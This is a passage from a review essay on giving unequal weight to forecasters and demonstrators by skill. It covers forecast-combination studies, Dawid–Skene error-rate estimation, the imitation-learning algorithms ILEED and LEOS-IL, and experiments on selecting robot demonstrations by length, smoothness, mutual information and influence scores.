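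Like Bates and Granger, Smith and Wallis advised analysts to ignore correlations, because estimating them makes the weights less certain. Claeskens and colleagues tested this in simulations, using 30 past observations to combine two forecasts. When the forecasts were about equally accurate, weights that took correlation into account gave a variance about 3–4% higher than equal weights in most cases, while weights based on accuracy alone usually raised it by less than 1%. When one forecast was much better, both kinds of estimated weights gave a lower variance than equal weights, by about 15% in the most favourable case.

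In *Combining Forecasts*, Elliott and Liao (2025) ask how much an analyst could gain even with perfect weights. They examined forecasts of US economic growth from a long-running survey of professional forecasters. Every pair of forecasters had positively correlated errors, and most had similar accuracy. Elliott and Liao compared equal weights with estimated ones on new data for all 6,648 groups of three who had forecast the same 40 or more periods. Equal weights did better in about half of the groups.

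Elliott and Liao then simulated many sets of forecasters with equal accuracy and various positive correlations. Perfect weights usually beat equal weights by less than 5%. But weights have to be estimated, and under the best conditions, estimating them for m forecasters from T past observations raises the squared error by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T. With seven forecasters and 100 observations, this increase is 6%, which is larger than the gain from perfect weights in nearly all of the simulated sets. With 200 observations, it is 3%, which is larger than the gain in 90% of the sets.

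These results apply to forecasters of equal accuracy, where weighting helps least. Economists who study the same published figures may be nearly equal in accuracy, but the members of many expert panels are not. In the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's statistical accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. This ratio exaggerates the difference in skill, because the score is a probability that falls very steeply as performance worsens, but the experts were still far from the near-equality that Elliott and Liao assume. This difference in how equal the experts are probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two literatures.

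### Averaging a few good judges

An analyst can use information about skill without estimating a precise weight for everyone, for example by ranking people by past performance and averaging the judgements of the best few equally. This keeps most of the benefit of averaging. With equally good judges whose errors are independent, an average of five has 80% less variance than one judge alone, and an average of fifty has 98% less. Averaging the best few is also safer than relying on the top-ranked person, because the analyst only has to find several of the better judges.

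*The wisdom of select crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) uses simulations and 90 data sets to show that averaging the judgments of five knowledgeable people works well in a wide range of settings. The data described in an early draft include about 31,700 laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures and prices, and 28,000 economic forecasts made between 1969 and 2009. The researchers ranked people by their past record, so later results did not affect who was chosen. In the draft, groups of three to six consistently beat the top-ranked individual and did at least as well as the whole crowd.

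Mannes and colleagues also found that people undervalue averaging. They told 96 adults about five forecasters whose attendance estimates for a film series were off by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Of the 96, 67 said the average of all five forecasts would be off by 30, as if errors in opposite directions never cancelled. People who think this way may prefer a small group of experts to a large crowd.

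Goldstein and colleagues tested select crowds on a much larger scale. Each week, a fantasy football manager names one footballer as captain, whose points count double. The researchers used data from earlier seasons to rank 61,635 managers whom they had kept out of the model's training data, then let groups of them vote on the captain for every week of the 2012–13 season:

| Way of choosing the captain | Points over the season |
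|---|---|
| Copy a random manager | 212 on average |
| Copy a random manager from the top 100 | 277 on average |
| Majority choice of all 61,635 managers | About 280 |
| Majority choice of a top-ranked group of up to 10,000 | More than 300 |

Of the top 10,000 managers, 93% scored less than 300 with their own choices, so the vote did better than most of the voters. Two schemes for weighting the votes improved the results only slightly. The advantage over the whole crowd was about 20 points, or half a point a week. It comes from a single season, and the groups overlapped, so their results are not independent confirmations.

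In a simple model by Goldstein and colleagues, adding voters who are better than chance can make a majority vote less accurate. The best voter is right 80% of the time, and each further voter is slightly less reliable, with accuracy approaching 50%. The vote is most accurate with the best 61 people. With thousands of voters, it is less accurate than the best person alone, because the many voters who are barely better than chance outvote the few reliable ones.

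Choosing a subset of forecasters can reduce error, but it risks discarding useful ones. Elliott and Liao prove that, under their assumptions, equal weights lose most when the best solution is to average some forecasters equally and ignore the rest, so they tested averaging the subset with the best past record. In one simulation, six of eight forecasters were near copies of one another and added nothing to the other two. With 100 past observations, the chosen subset had an average squared error of 1.53, compared with 1.61 for estimated weights and 1.74 for an average of all eight. When only one of the eight was redundant, the chosen subset's error was 1.21, higher than the full average's 1.16. The search sometimes discarded useful forecasters because they had been unlucky.

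Ranking people by individual accuracy also doesn't account for how their errors combine. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014), Budescu and Chen measure each person's contribution, which is how much worse the crowd does without them. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 90, 92 and 114. Their average is 98.7, an error of 1.3. Without the third person, the average is 91, an error of 9. The third person made the worst guess but the largest contribution, because the other two guessed too low. One such result could easily be luck, so Budescu and Chen average each person's contributions over many questions. They then discard people whose average is negative and weight the rest by their contributions.

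Budescu and Chen weighted forecasters by how much each one improved the group's forecast. Among 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, these contribution weights beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. They found similar results with economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. They attribute the success mainly to identifying people who consistently outperform the crowd, so the method seems to rely on persistent skill as well as on people making different errors.

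The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament on world events, picked a small group of "superforecasters" with excellent records from more than 3,000 volunteers. Colson and Cooke describe this as giving zero weight to 98% of the participants. The project also had forecasters discuss questions with one another, so selection may not explain all of its success. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events, with polls that ask for probabilities. Both methods identified elite forecasters equally well, and those forecasters had an advantage in both. The paper recommends that managers use small, select crowds.

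### Conditions that favour unequal weights

Whether performance weights beat equal weights depends most on how widely skill varies. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was the strongest predictor of how much performance weighting helped on held-out questions, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Weighting is therefore more promising for a mix of novice and professional demonstrators than for a team who have all passed the same course. This doesn't establish that weighting improves a trained robot.

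Performance weights also require enough test questions for the number of people. In the same studies, they beat equal weights by a factor of 1.22 when researchers calculated them from a tenth of the questions, and by 1.53 when they used nine tenths. Estimating a full set of weights for a large group takes far more data. By Elliott and Liao's formula, a project with 50 operators would need about 1,000 test tasks that every operator had attempted to keep the loss from estimating the weights below 5%. It would need fewer if it scored each operator separately and ignored correlations, or if it sorted the operators into a few broad skill levels.

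For performance weights to beat equal weights, the task has to remain stable, because the weights describe past performance. If the best weights change over time, an analyst who uses all the data gets an average of old and new weights. Using only recent data avoids this but leaves fewer observations, which makes the estimates noisier. An operator who was best with one robot arm may not be best with its replacement, and weights based on tests with the old arm could then do worse than equal weights.

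Finally, the best judges must not share the error the analyst hopes to remove. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes a crowd whose average estimate of the number of Roman emperors was 19.5. The true number was 134. Stafford suspects that most people thought only of the famous ones. Performance weights could help here only if test questions on Roman history picked out the few people who knew better.

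## Inferring a demonstrator's skill from the demonstrations

A learner can estimate skill without test questions by comparing what different people did. This helps when the people who made an old set of recordings are unavailable, or when nobody has an answer key, as is true of many tasks. The methods descend from one that two statisticians devised for medical records.

### Scoring people without an answer key

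*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. The method starts by guessing the answers. It then scores each person against the guesses, uses the scores to make better guesses, and repeats until the results stop changing.

Suppose five driving instructors watch eight video clips and say whether the driver should brake (Y) or not (N):

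| Instructor | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Clip 5 | Clip 6 | Clip 7 | Clip 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y | N | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y |
| B | Y | N | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y |
| C | N | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | N |
| D | Y | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | N |
| E | Y | N | N | N | Y | N | N | N |
| Majority | Y | N | Y | N | Y | Y | N | N |

The majority answers serve as the first guess. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) notes that this common starting point treats everyone as equally accurate. A and B agree with the majority on seven clips, and C, D and E on six. A perfect record would give an infinite log-odds weight, so add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record. The two rounds then go as follows:

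| | Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C, D and E | Weight of A and B, each | Weight of C, D and E, each | Total for braking in clip 8 | Total against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 2.77 | 2.54 |
| Round 2 | 9/10 | 6/10 | 2.20 | 0.41 | 4.39 | 1.22 |

In round 1, A and B narrowly outweigh the other three on clip 8, so the guess for that clip changes from N to Y. C, D and E carry less weight because each had disagreed with everyone else on two other clips. The change raises the scores of A and B and lowers the others' scores. In round 2 no answer changes, so the procedure stops. The final accuracies match those in Shapley and Grofman's panel of five, but here the procedure estimated them.

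The example simplifies the method in two ways. First, it gives each person a single accuracy, which *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) calls the one-coin model. Dawid and Skene's version gives each person a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each possible answer for each correct answer. Second, the example commits to one answer per clip in every round, whereas the full method keeps probabilities. If the example kept probabilities and started with braking as likely as not, the chance that the driver should brake in clip 8 would be 56% after the first round and 83% after the second.

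Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which they called "slow but sure", can settle on a poor solution. If it starts with every answer equally likely in every case, all the scores are uninformative and its estimates never change. Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011) point this out in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*. They also question Dawid and Skene's own example, in which five anaesthetists sorted 45 patients into four categories. One patient received four votes for category 3 and three for category 4. The algorithm gave category 4 a 100% probability for this patient, even though category 4 was the least used and the anaesthetists agreed unanimously on only one patient in it. The data therefore contained little evidence of how reliably anyone recognised that category.

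Some of the false certainty comes from treating votes as independent. One anaesthetist assessed each patient three times, and the algorithm counted these as assessments from different people. Zhao and colleagues' alternative gives a 73% chance of category 3. It averages the evidence from different people, whereas Dawid and Skene multiply it, so it would be more cautious even if the votes were independent.

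### Why demonstrations are harder to score than labels

All five instructors watched the same clips, so the learner could compare their answers directly. But demonstrators often never face the same situation twice, or one that another demonstrator faced. Each action also affects which situations come next. A novice who drops a cup must then pick it up from the floor, which may be harder than anything the expert had to do. A learner that ignored this would count the same lack of skill twice.

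There may also be no single right answer to score people against. Two drivers can pass a fallen branch on different sides without either making a mistake. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* lists these differences as the main obstacles to using Dawid and Skene's idea for imitation. Its 2022 algorithm, ILEED, replaces the table of answers with a policy, which can give several actions a high probability. It also uses a neural network to recognise similar situations, so it can compare people who haven't been in exactly the same one.

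### How ILEED estimates expertise

ILEED describes each situation s by a short list of numbers, f(s), saying how much each of several skills matters there. It describes each person i by a list of the same length, ωᵢ, saying how good that person is at each skill. Nobody names the skills in advance. The learner multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results, and converts the total into an expertise level between 0 and 1:

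ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(s)·ωᵢ)).

The person's policy is then a mixture of the best policy and random action:

Pr(action) = ρ × (best policy's probability) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions).

ILEED estimates the best policy, the situation lists and the personal lists together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the recorded actions most probable. If every expertise level were 1, this would be ordinary behavioural cloning.

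The paper gives an example with three actions and two demonstrators. In the first situation, the best policy chooses the three actions 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. The first person does the same, but the second chooses them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Behavioural cloning averages the two and chooses the first action 60% of the time. ILEED gives the first person a level of 1 and the second a level of 0.143, which reproduces both records:

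0.143 × 0.8 + 0.857 / 3 = 0.40.

The formula also determines how much each recorded action counts when ILEED adjusts the best policy. An action's weight is the estimated probability that it came from that policy and not from the random part. In this example, all of the first person's actions have a weight of 1. If the second person chooses the first action, its weight is 0.143 × 0.8 / 0.40 = 0.29, and if they choose either of the others, its weight is 0.05. A weak demonstrator's actions therefore count for more when they agree with the learner's current estimate of the best policy.

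For a robot arm, whose movements vary continuously, ILEED assumes that less skilled people scatter more widely around the best movement. Someone with an expertise level of 0.5 has twice the variance of someone at level 1, so by the inverse-variance rule their recordings should count half as much.

Records from one situation are not enough to determine the skill levels. The records in the example would be exactly the same if the best policy always chose the first action, the first person were at level 0.7 and the second were at 0.1. ILEED can rule this out only by using records from related situations. In the paper's second situation, which requires both skills, the two people never choose the first action. If their levels were as low as this alternative implies, each would choose it at random about a quarter of the time. The ILEED paper proves that the best policy can be recovered when situations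 overlap in this way, but the proof assumes that the learner already knows the situation lists, which in practice it also has to estimate.

ILEED's fitting can also get stuck on a poor solution, as Dawid and Skene's method can. On a simulated task of avoiding obstacles, a single run of ILEED beat the average demonstrator in 37% of trials. Running it from 20 random starting points and keeping the most likely solution raised this to 84%.

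### Simulated demonstrators and chess players

The first tests used small grid worlds in which a simulated agent moves from square to square. The researchers made ten demonstrators by adding random actions to a trained policy. In one version, a single demonstrator was competent (level 0.99) and the other nine acted almost entirely at random (level 0.01). In another, all ten were competent. The best possible reward is slightly below 1:

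| Grid world | Cloning, one competent | ILEED, one competent | Cloning, ten competent | ILEED, ten competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a square | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pass through a gap in lava | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Avoid obstacles | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Find a key and open a door | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

ILEED did much better than cloning on three of the four tasks when only one demonstrator was competent. But on the two hardest tasks it also did much better when all ten were equally competent. Random actions by the demonstrators cannot explain cloning's score of 0.63 on the obstacle task, because a policy with ten times as many random actions still scored 0.94. Part of ILEED's advantage in these tests must therefore come from something other than identifying the better demonstrators.

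Random errors are also the easiest kind to correct for, because a learner with enough data can take the most common action. With five actions and one competent demonstrator in ten, the right action would still make up about 29% of the pooled records, and each wrong one about 18%. ILEED's advantage on such data is that it may need fewer recordings.

The more demanding three-skills test joined three of the grid worlds end to end and used three demonstrators, each an expert in one world. When the demonstrators followed the expert policy only 1% of the time outside their speciality, ILEED scored 0.70 on average over the three worlds, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for plain cloning. ILEED's score fell to 0.19 when it gave each person a single expertise level, and to 0.10 when it did not know who had made each recording. When the demonstrators followed the expert policy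 at least half of the time outside their speciality, the best of them outscored ILEED.

Letting expertise vary with the situation helped only in the three-skills test, so the researchers used one expertise level per person in the other experiments. The three-skills test had three unrelated tasks and three perfect specialists. Real demonstrators' strengths probably overlap more, which would make them harder to separate and the benefit smaller.

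ILEED can also rank people on a task it cannot learn to do well. The researchers took king-and-pawn endings from about ten million online chess games and divided the players into five groups by rating. ILEED did not see the ratings, but its estimated skill levels put the groups in the right order: 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. The chance of guessing this order is 1 in 120. But the top two groups are almost tied, and ranking large groups is easier than ranking individuals. The levels also have no absolute meaning, because they measure closeness to a policy that played badly. The researchers roughly estimate that this policy blundered into a forced checkmate on about 3% of moves, compared with 4% for cloning and 12% for random play.

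As with performance weights, wide differences in skill make the task easier. In another version of the obstacle task, ILEED ranked ten demonstrators perfectly when their skill levels ran from 0.05 to 0.95, but misranked some when the levels ran from 0.15 to 0.85. The average level was the same in both groups, but the learned policy scored 0.86 with the wider range and 0.73 with the narrower one.

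### Six people and a square nut

The best test of ILEED on people uses the robomimic data. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) collected these data for *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* from six operators who remotely controlled simulated robot arms. Two operators were experienced (labelled "better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"), and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Less skilled operators typically take longer, move less smoothly and make mistakes such as missing a grasp.

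In the Square task, the arm has to pick up a square nut and fit it onto a rod. The table compares ILEED with BC-RNN, a form of behavioural cloning that takes recent observations into account as well as the current one. It gives the percentage of trials in which the trained policy succeeded:

| Operators in the training data | BC-RNN | ILEED | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
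| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0 |
| Average | 61.6 | 66.4 | 4.8 |

ILEED gained most when both operators came from the same skill group, less when the data combined two groups, and nothing when all six operators were pooled. If the gains came from telling skilled operators from unskilled ones, they should have been largest when the data mixed the two. Operators within a group may still have differed, but it is hard to see why those differences would matter more than the differences between groups.

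A more likely explanation is that ILEED's extra parameter, which adjusts how much it expects each person's movements to vary, helps when there is little data. The single groups had 100 demonstrations, the pairs 200 and the full set 300. Shuffling the operators' names, as Cooke and colleagues shuffled experts' answers, would test this, because if ILEED did as well with shuffled names, estimating skill would have contributed nothing. The comparison is also imprecise. Each figure is an average of three training runs, the results for BC-RNN come from the earlier study, and some of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

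BC-RNN's results suggest another reason why estimating expertise helped so little. Adding demonstrations from inexperienced operators to those from experienced ones raised its success rate from 66.0% to 73.3%, but lowered that of plain behavioural cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%. A learner that can use recent history may cope with demonstrations of uneven quality without information about who made them. Skill still mattered, since Mandlekar and colleagues got 84% from 200 demonstrations by a single experienced operator, compared with 78% from the 300 demonstrations by all six operators.

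### How LEOS-IL uses the identity of the demonstrator

Pan and colleagues' newer algorithm, LEOS-IL, uses the mixture model described earlier, in which a fraction α of each person's records comes from the best policy and the rest from a shared worse one. To estimate these fractions, it first trains a classifier to predict who produced each action.

Knowing who tends to do something is informative because skilled people do good things more often. Suppose two people supply equal numbers of records, with α = 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If an action came from the best policy, there is a 90% chance that the first person produced it. If it came from the worse policy, the chance is 10%. When the classifier gives a 74% chance that an action is the first person's, the probability that the action is good is

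(0.74 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8.

If both people had the same α, the denominator would be zero and their identities would reveal nothing about quality.

Since α is unknown, LEOS-IL starts with random values between 0.1 and 0.9. It trains the classifier, converts the guesses into optimality scores, and sets each person's α to the share of their actions that score above 0.5. Then it repeats these steps with the new values. This is close to Dawid and Skene's procedure, but it estimates the optimality of each action instead of the answers, and α instead of accuracy.

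LEOS-IL restarts training if the estimated values of α are almost identical, because this usually means that training has failed. This rule assumes that demonstrators differ in skill, so it would keep rejecting the correct estimates for a team whose members were equally skilled.

A human expert also has to check at least one scored action, because the algorithm can separate good actions from bad ones without identifying which group is good. Pan and colleagues used five checks in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well.

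In the second stage, the learner practises the task and receives higher rewards for actions with higher optimality scores. Practice takes it into situations the demonstrators never reached, where the scores may be wrong. LEOS-IL therefore keeps retraining the scoring model, using the learner's own attempts as examples of bad behaviour. It also updates its list of good demonstrations by selecting the highest-scoring records, up to a fixed share of the total.

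Treating every attempt as bad becomes a mistake once the learner is skilled, so LEOS-IL freezes the list when the list stops changing much. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, with α between 0.1 and 0.9, the average reward was 6,085 with freezing and 2,130 without it.

### Results with wide and narrow ranges of skill

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL with six simulated demonstrators who mixed the actions of a fully trained policy with those of a half-trained one. In one test the good fractions ran from 0.1 to 0.9, and in the other from 0.05 to 0.15. The table includes GAIL, an older method in which the learner practises until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrators'. Rewards are comparable only within a row:

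| Simulated body | Range of α | Cloning | ILEED | GAIL, all data | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 21 | 17 | 77 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 0.1–0.9 | 308 | 440 | 949 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
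| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 28 | 34 | 37 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 0.05–0.15 | 437 | 605 | 738 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL came close to GAIL trained on only the good actions, and sometimes beat it. Its lead over ILEED and cloning overstates the value of estimating expertise, because LEOS-IL practises, while those two methods learn only from recordings. GAIL practises too, so comparing LEOS-IL with GAIL trained on all the data is fairer, and LEOS-IL still earned two to five times as much reward.

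In the wide range, the estimates of α had an average error below 0.004 on every task. In the narrow range, LEOS-IL ranked the six demonstrators correctly but overrated them all. On Ant, it estimated that 15% to 25% of their actions were good, when the true figures were 5% to 15%. Only about half of the actions it labelled good were actually good. After practice and relabelling, this share rose to 98%.

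Some of that improvement came from information that a real project would lack. Pan and colleagues set the share of records that LEOS-IL lists as good to the true average, which was 10% in the narrow test. Setting it to 20% cut the reward on Ant from 5,932 to 1,757, while setting it to 5% made almost no difference. Guessing low therefore seems safer, but even a low guess requires a rough idea of how good the demonstrators are. LEOS-IL therefore needs more outside information than one expert check.

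### Random errors, shared habits and differences of style

The three methods make different assumptions about what bad behaviour looks like, and these largely determine when each will work:

| Method | Model of bad behaviour | What makes it treat some behaviour as good |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | Each person has their own pattern of errors | Usually the majority's answers, at the start |
| ILEED | Random action, or wider scatter around the best movement | It fits a consistent pattern better than randomness does |
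| LEOS-IL | Actions from one worse policy that everyone shares | An expert's check |

Suppose one driver correctly brakes early before a bend 90% of the time, and two others brake late 90% of the time. If these are the only two actions, the most likely solution under ILEED's model is that late braking is best. The two late brakers get a level of 0.8, because 0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9, and the good driver gets 0. This solution fits two drivers exactly and treats one as random, whereas the correct solution would treat two as random. Dawid and Skene's method gives the same wrong answer if it starts from the majority. For LEOS-IL, two solutions fit equally well, one with early braking as the good behaviour and one with late braking, and the expert's check can show which is right.

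Pan and colleagues' experiments support this analysis, since their half-trained policy made systematic errors and ILEED did no better than cloning on several tasks. Demonstrator identities also let LEOS-IL learn when most of the data are bad. Zare and colleagues describe a cloning method that ignores identities and gives more weight to actions that were more probable under its previous policy. It finds the best policy only if most demonstrations are good.

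However, LEOS-IL's model is restrictive too, since it does not fit people who make different kinds of mistake. Pan and colleagues' simulated demonstrators all shared the same worse policy, as the algorithm assumes, and the experiments included no human demonstrators. ILEED's grid-world tests also favoured it, because all the errors were random.

Neither algorithm can reliably distinguish a difference in style from a difference in skill. Suppose two equally good drivers meet a fallen branch, and one always passes on the left while the other always passes on the right. If those are the only two actions, ILEED's model fits the records best when it rates one driver as an expert and the other as acting at random. Which driver gets which rating depends on where the fitting starts. LEOS-IL's model also fits perfectly with one driver at α = 1 and the other at α = 0. If the expert reviewer approves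 a recording of the first driver, LEOS-IL will treat everything the second driver did as wrong.

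## Whether selecting demonstrations improves the trained policy

Researchers can test premise 4 directly in robot learning, because they can count how often a trained robot succeeds. Most of this work tests selection, the crudest form of unequal weighting. A program scores every demonstration, then gives those with the best scores a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero.

### Better than random, better than everything, or nearly as good with less

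If a policy trained on selected demonstrations outperforms one trained on a random subset of the same size, the score is picking out useful demonstrations. This result doesn't justify discarding the rest, because training on all of them may work better still. Selection may also achieve nearly the same success as the full set with less data. Papers often use evidence for one of these benefits to claim another.

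Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested all three in *CuraEval* on recordings by the robomimic operators, with 300 successful demonstrations for each of two main tasks. They kept 25%, 50% or 75% of these demonstrations according to various scores, then trained policies on each selection, on random subsets of the same sizes, and on all 300. The main experiments took 267 training runs and 44,100 test episodes.

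The table shows the success rates on Square, the nut-fitting task, when the score is simply length and shorter demonstrations are better. The learner is Diffusion Policy, a form of behavioural cloning that produces each action by gradually removing noise from a random one. With all 300 demonstrations it succeeded 79.7% of the time. The differences come from unrounded averages:

| Share kept | Random subset | Shortest demonstrations | Gain from choosing | Loss from having less data | Net change |
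|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 63.0% | +0.5 | −17.2 | −16.7 |
| 50% | 70.7% | 76.5% | +5.8 | −9.0 | −3.2 |
| 75% | 76.3% | 80.4% | +4.2 | −3.4 | +0.8 |

Policies trained on the shortest half of the demonstrations beat those trained on a random half, but the gain did not make up for losing 150 demonstrations. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no subset selected by any score significantly beat the full dataset, either on Square or on the easier Can task, where the robot moves a can between bins.

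The experiment was too small to rule out a useful improvement from selecting demonstrations, such as a gain of five percentage points. On Square, the two best selections each kept three quarters of the data, and the policies trained on them succeeded 82.4% and 82.0% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for their advantage over training on all the data run from −0.9 to 6.4 points and from −1.5 to 6.1 points.

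The advantage over random selection is also less certain than it looks. Xu and colleagues tested only one random half on Square. It may have been an unlucky draw, since eight of their nine ways of choosing a half beat it, including some that rank demonstrations very differently. One of the nine scores picked the same 150 demonstrations as length did. Policies trained on them averaged 76.0% in one set of six runs and 76.5% in the other, but only the second result was significantly better than random.

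Whether 76.5% from half the data is good enough depends on how large a drop in performance a user will accept, and Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should set this tolerance in advance. A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. Selecting from existing recordings could reduce computation, but not the work of recording, which is already done. These experiments used the same number of training steps for every subset of a task's demonstrations.

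### How the evaluation changed the answer

Xu and colleagues first tested each policy at several points during training, with 50 trials each time, and reported the best result. By this measure, keeping the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations raised success on Square from 76.7% to 86.7%. They then tested only the final version of each policy, with 200 trials and a common set of starting conditions. In the same three pairs of training runs, policies trained on all the data now succeeded in 80.5% of trials, and those trained on the selection in 79.5%. For BC-RNN, the form of cloning that uses recent history, selection raised success from 76.0% to 82.7% by the first measure but lowered it from 67.2% to 66.2% by the second. Neither loss was large enough to show that selection did harm.

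Reporting the best of many test scores inflates the result through luck. If 20 versions of a policy each have a true success rate of 80%, the best of their 20 scores from 50 trials will average about 90%. This inflation can't be the whole explanation, because the full-data score for Diffusion Policy rose under the stricter test. Xu and colleagues changed three things and did not separate their effects.

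### Length and smoothness

Skilled operators usually finish sooner, so a demonstration's length is an easy-to-measure indicator of skill. The shortest quarter of the Square demonstrations included 60 by the most skilled operators and only three by the least skilled. A policy trained on these 75 still did no better than one trained on a random 75. The comparison is a little unfair to the short demonstrations, which averaged 159 recorded steps against 269 for the whole set and so gave the learner about 41% less data. Their higher quality may have made up for this.

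Smoothness scores measure how shaky a movement is, often by its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Keeping the half of the demonstrations with the least jerk gave 77.6% on Square, about the same as keeping the shortest half, although the rankings by jerk and by length had a correlation of −0.24.

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a score based on power spectral density. A Fourier transform splits a movement into slow and fast oscillations, and a shaky hand should add power to the fast ones. But the score adds up the power at all frequencies, so it ignores how the power divides between slow and fast. Xu and colleagues use a standard result, Parseval's identity, to rewrite the total without any frequencies:

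score = T × (sum of |x(t)|² over all steps) = T² × (average of |x(t)|²),

where T is the number of recorded steps and x(t) is the position of the robot's hand at step t. Shuffling the positions into a random order would make the movement extremely jerky without changing the score. The average of |x(t)|² varies by only about 4% between demonstrations of the same task, so the ranking depends almost entirely on T. A demonstration with 360 steps scores about five times as high as one with 160. On Square, the score's rank correlation with length was 0.999, and this was the score that chose the same half as length.

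Sojib and colleagues report that their score identifies good demonstrations better than path length does. But path length is the distance the hand travels, while their score mostly measures time.

Time may be a good enough measure when many of the demonstrators are beginners. Sojib and colleagues also tested the score on 300 demonstrations per task from 15 non-experts, whose recordings contain a lot of trial and error. With policies that received exact object positions instead of camera images, discarding the worse-scoring half raised success from 31% to 86% on Can and from 44% to 79% on Square. On the robomimic version of Square, the same method raised success only from 87% to 90%. The researchers did not train policies on random halves, but a random half is unlikely to have added 55 points on Can.

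In a test with a real robot, five older adults demonstrated how to open a microwave. Sojib and colleagues used each person's recordings to fine-tune π0.5, a general-purpose robot model. Keeping only the best-scoring 60% of recordings raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, and the rate improved for all five people. Each individual rate comes from only 20 trials.

### Mutual information

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, look for demonstrations with varied actions that are predictable from the situation. Their score, DemInf, estimates how much each demonstration contributes to the mutual information between situations S and actions A:

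I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S).

H(A) is the entropy of the actions, a measure of how varied they are, and H(A | S) is the entropy that remains once the situation is known. Suppose a cup is equally often on the left and on the right. Someone who always reaches towards it has H(A) = 1 bit and H(A | S) = 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 0 for someone who reaches at random or who always reaches left, and 0.53 bits for someone who reaches towards the cup 90% of the time.

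A person who always reached away from the cup would also get 1 bit, because the measure reflects consistency, not correctness. Hejna and colleagues therefore assume that every demonstration completes the task. They also warn that long pauses can raise the score, since doing nothing is very predictable.

For real recordings, the method compresses situations and actions into short lists of numbers and estimates the entropies from the distances between neighbouring points. With a simple cloning method that learned from images, filtering the data by this score improved success on Can by more than 10% compared with training on all the data. On Square, it was the only score tested that gave better results than training on all the data.

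Whether selection appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. In a test with a real robot, operators recorded 60 demonstrations of putting a pen in a cup and deliberately made mistakes in half of them. A policy trained on the half chosen by DemInf did far better than one trained on a random half, but slightly worse than one trained on all 60. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this harder task needed more data, even if some of it was poor.

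### Influence functions

Length, smoothness and mutual information describe the demonstrations but don't measure what a policy learns from them. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, use this to estimate each demonstration's effect on success. They train a policy on all the data and let it attempt the task, 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot. Each trial gets a result R of 1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate how strongly each demonstration pushed the policy towards the actions it took in each trial. Leaving out a constant for the length of the trial,

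score = average over trials of (R × the demonstration's total influence on the actions in that trial).

CUPID gives a demonstration a low score if it encouraged what the policy did in failed trials. In one experiment, a robot had to put a box under a shelf. Demonstrators slid the box into place in 80 demonstrations, and in another 40 they picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. CUPID ranked the pick-and-place demonstrations higher, and policies trained on its selections succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. DemInf ranked the sliding demonstrations higher because they were smoother and more predictable, and the policy trained on its selections kept failing.

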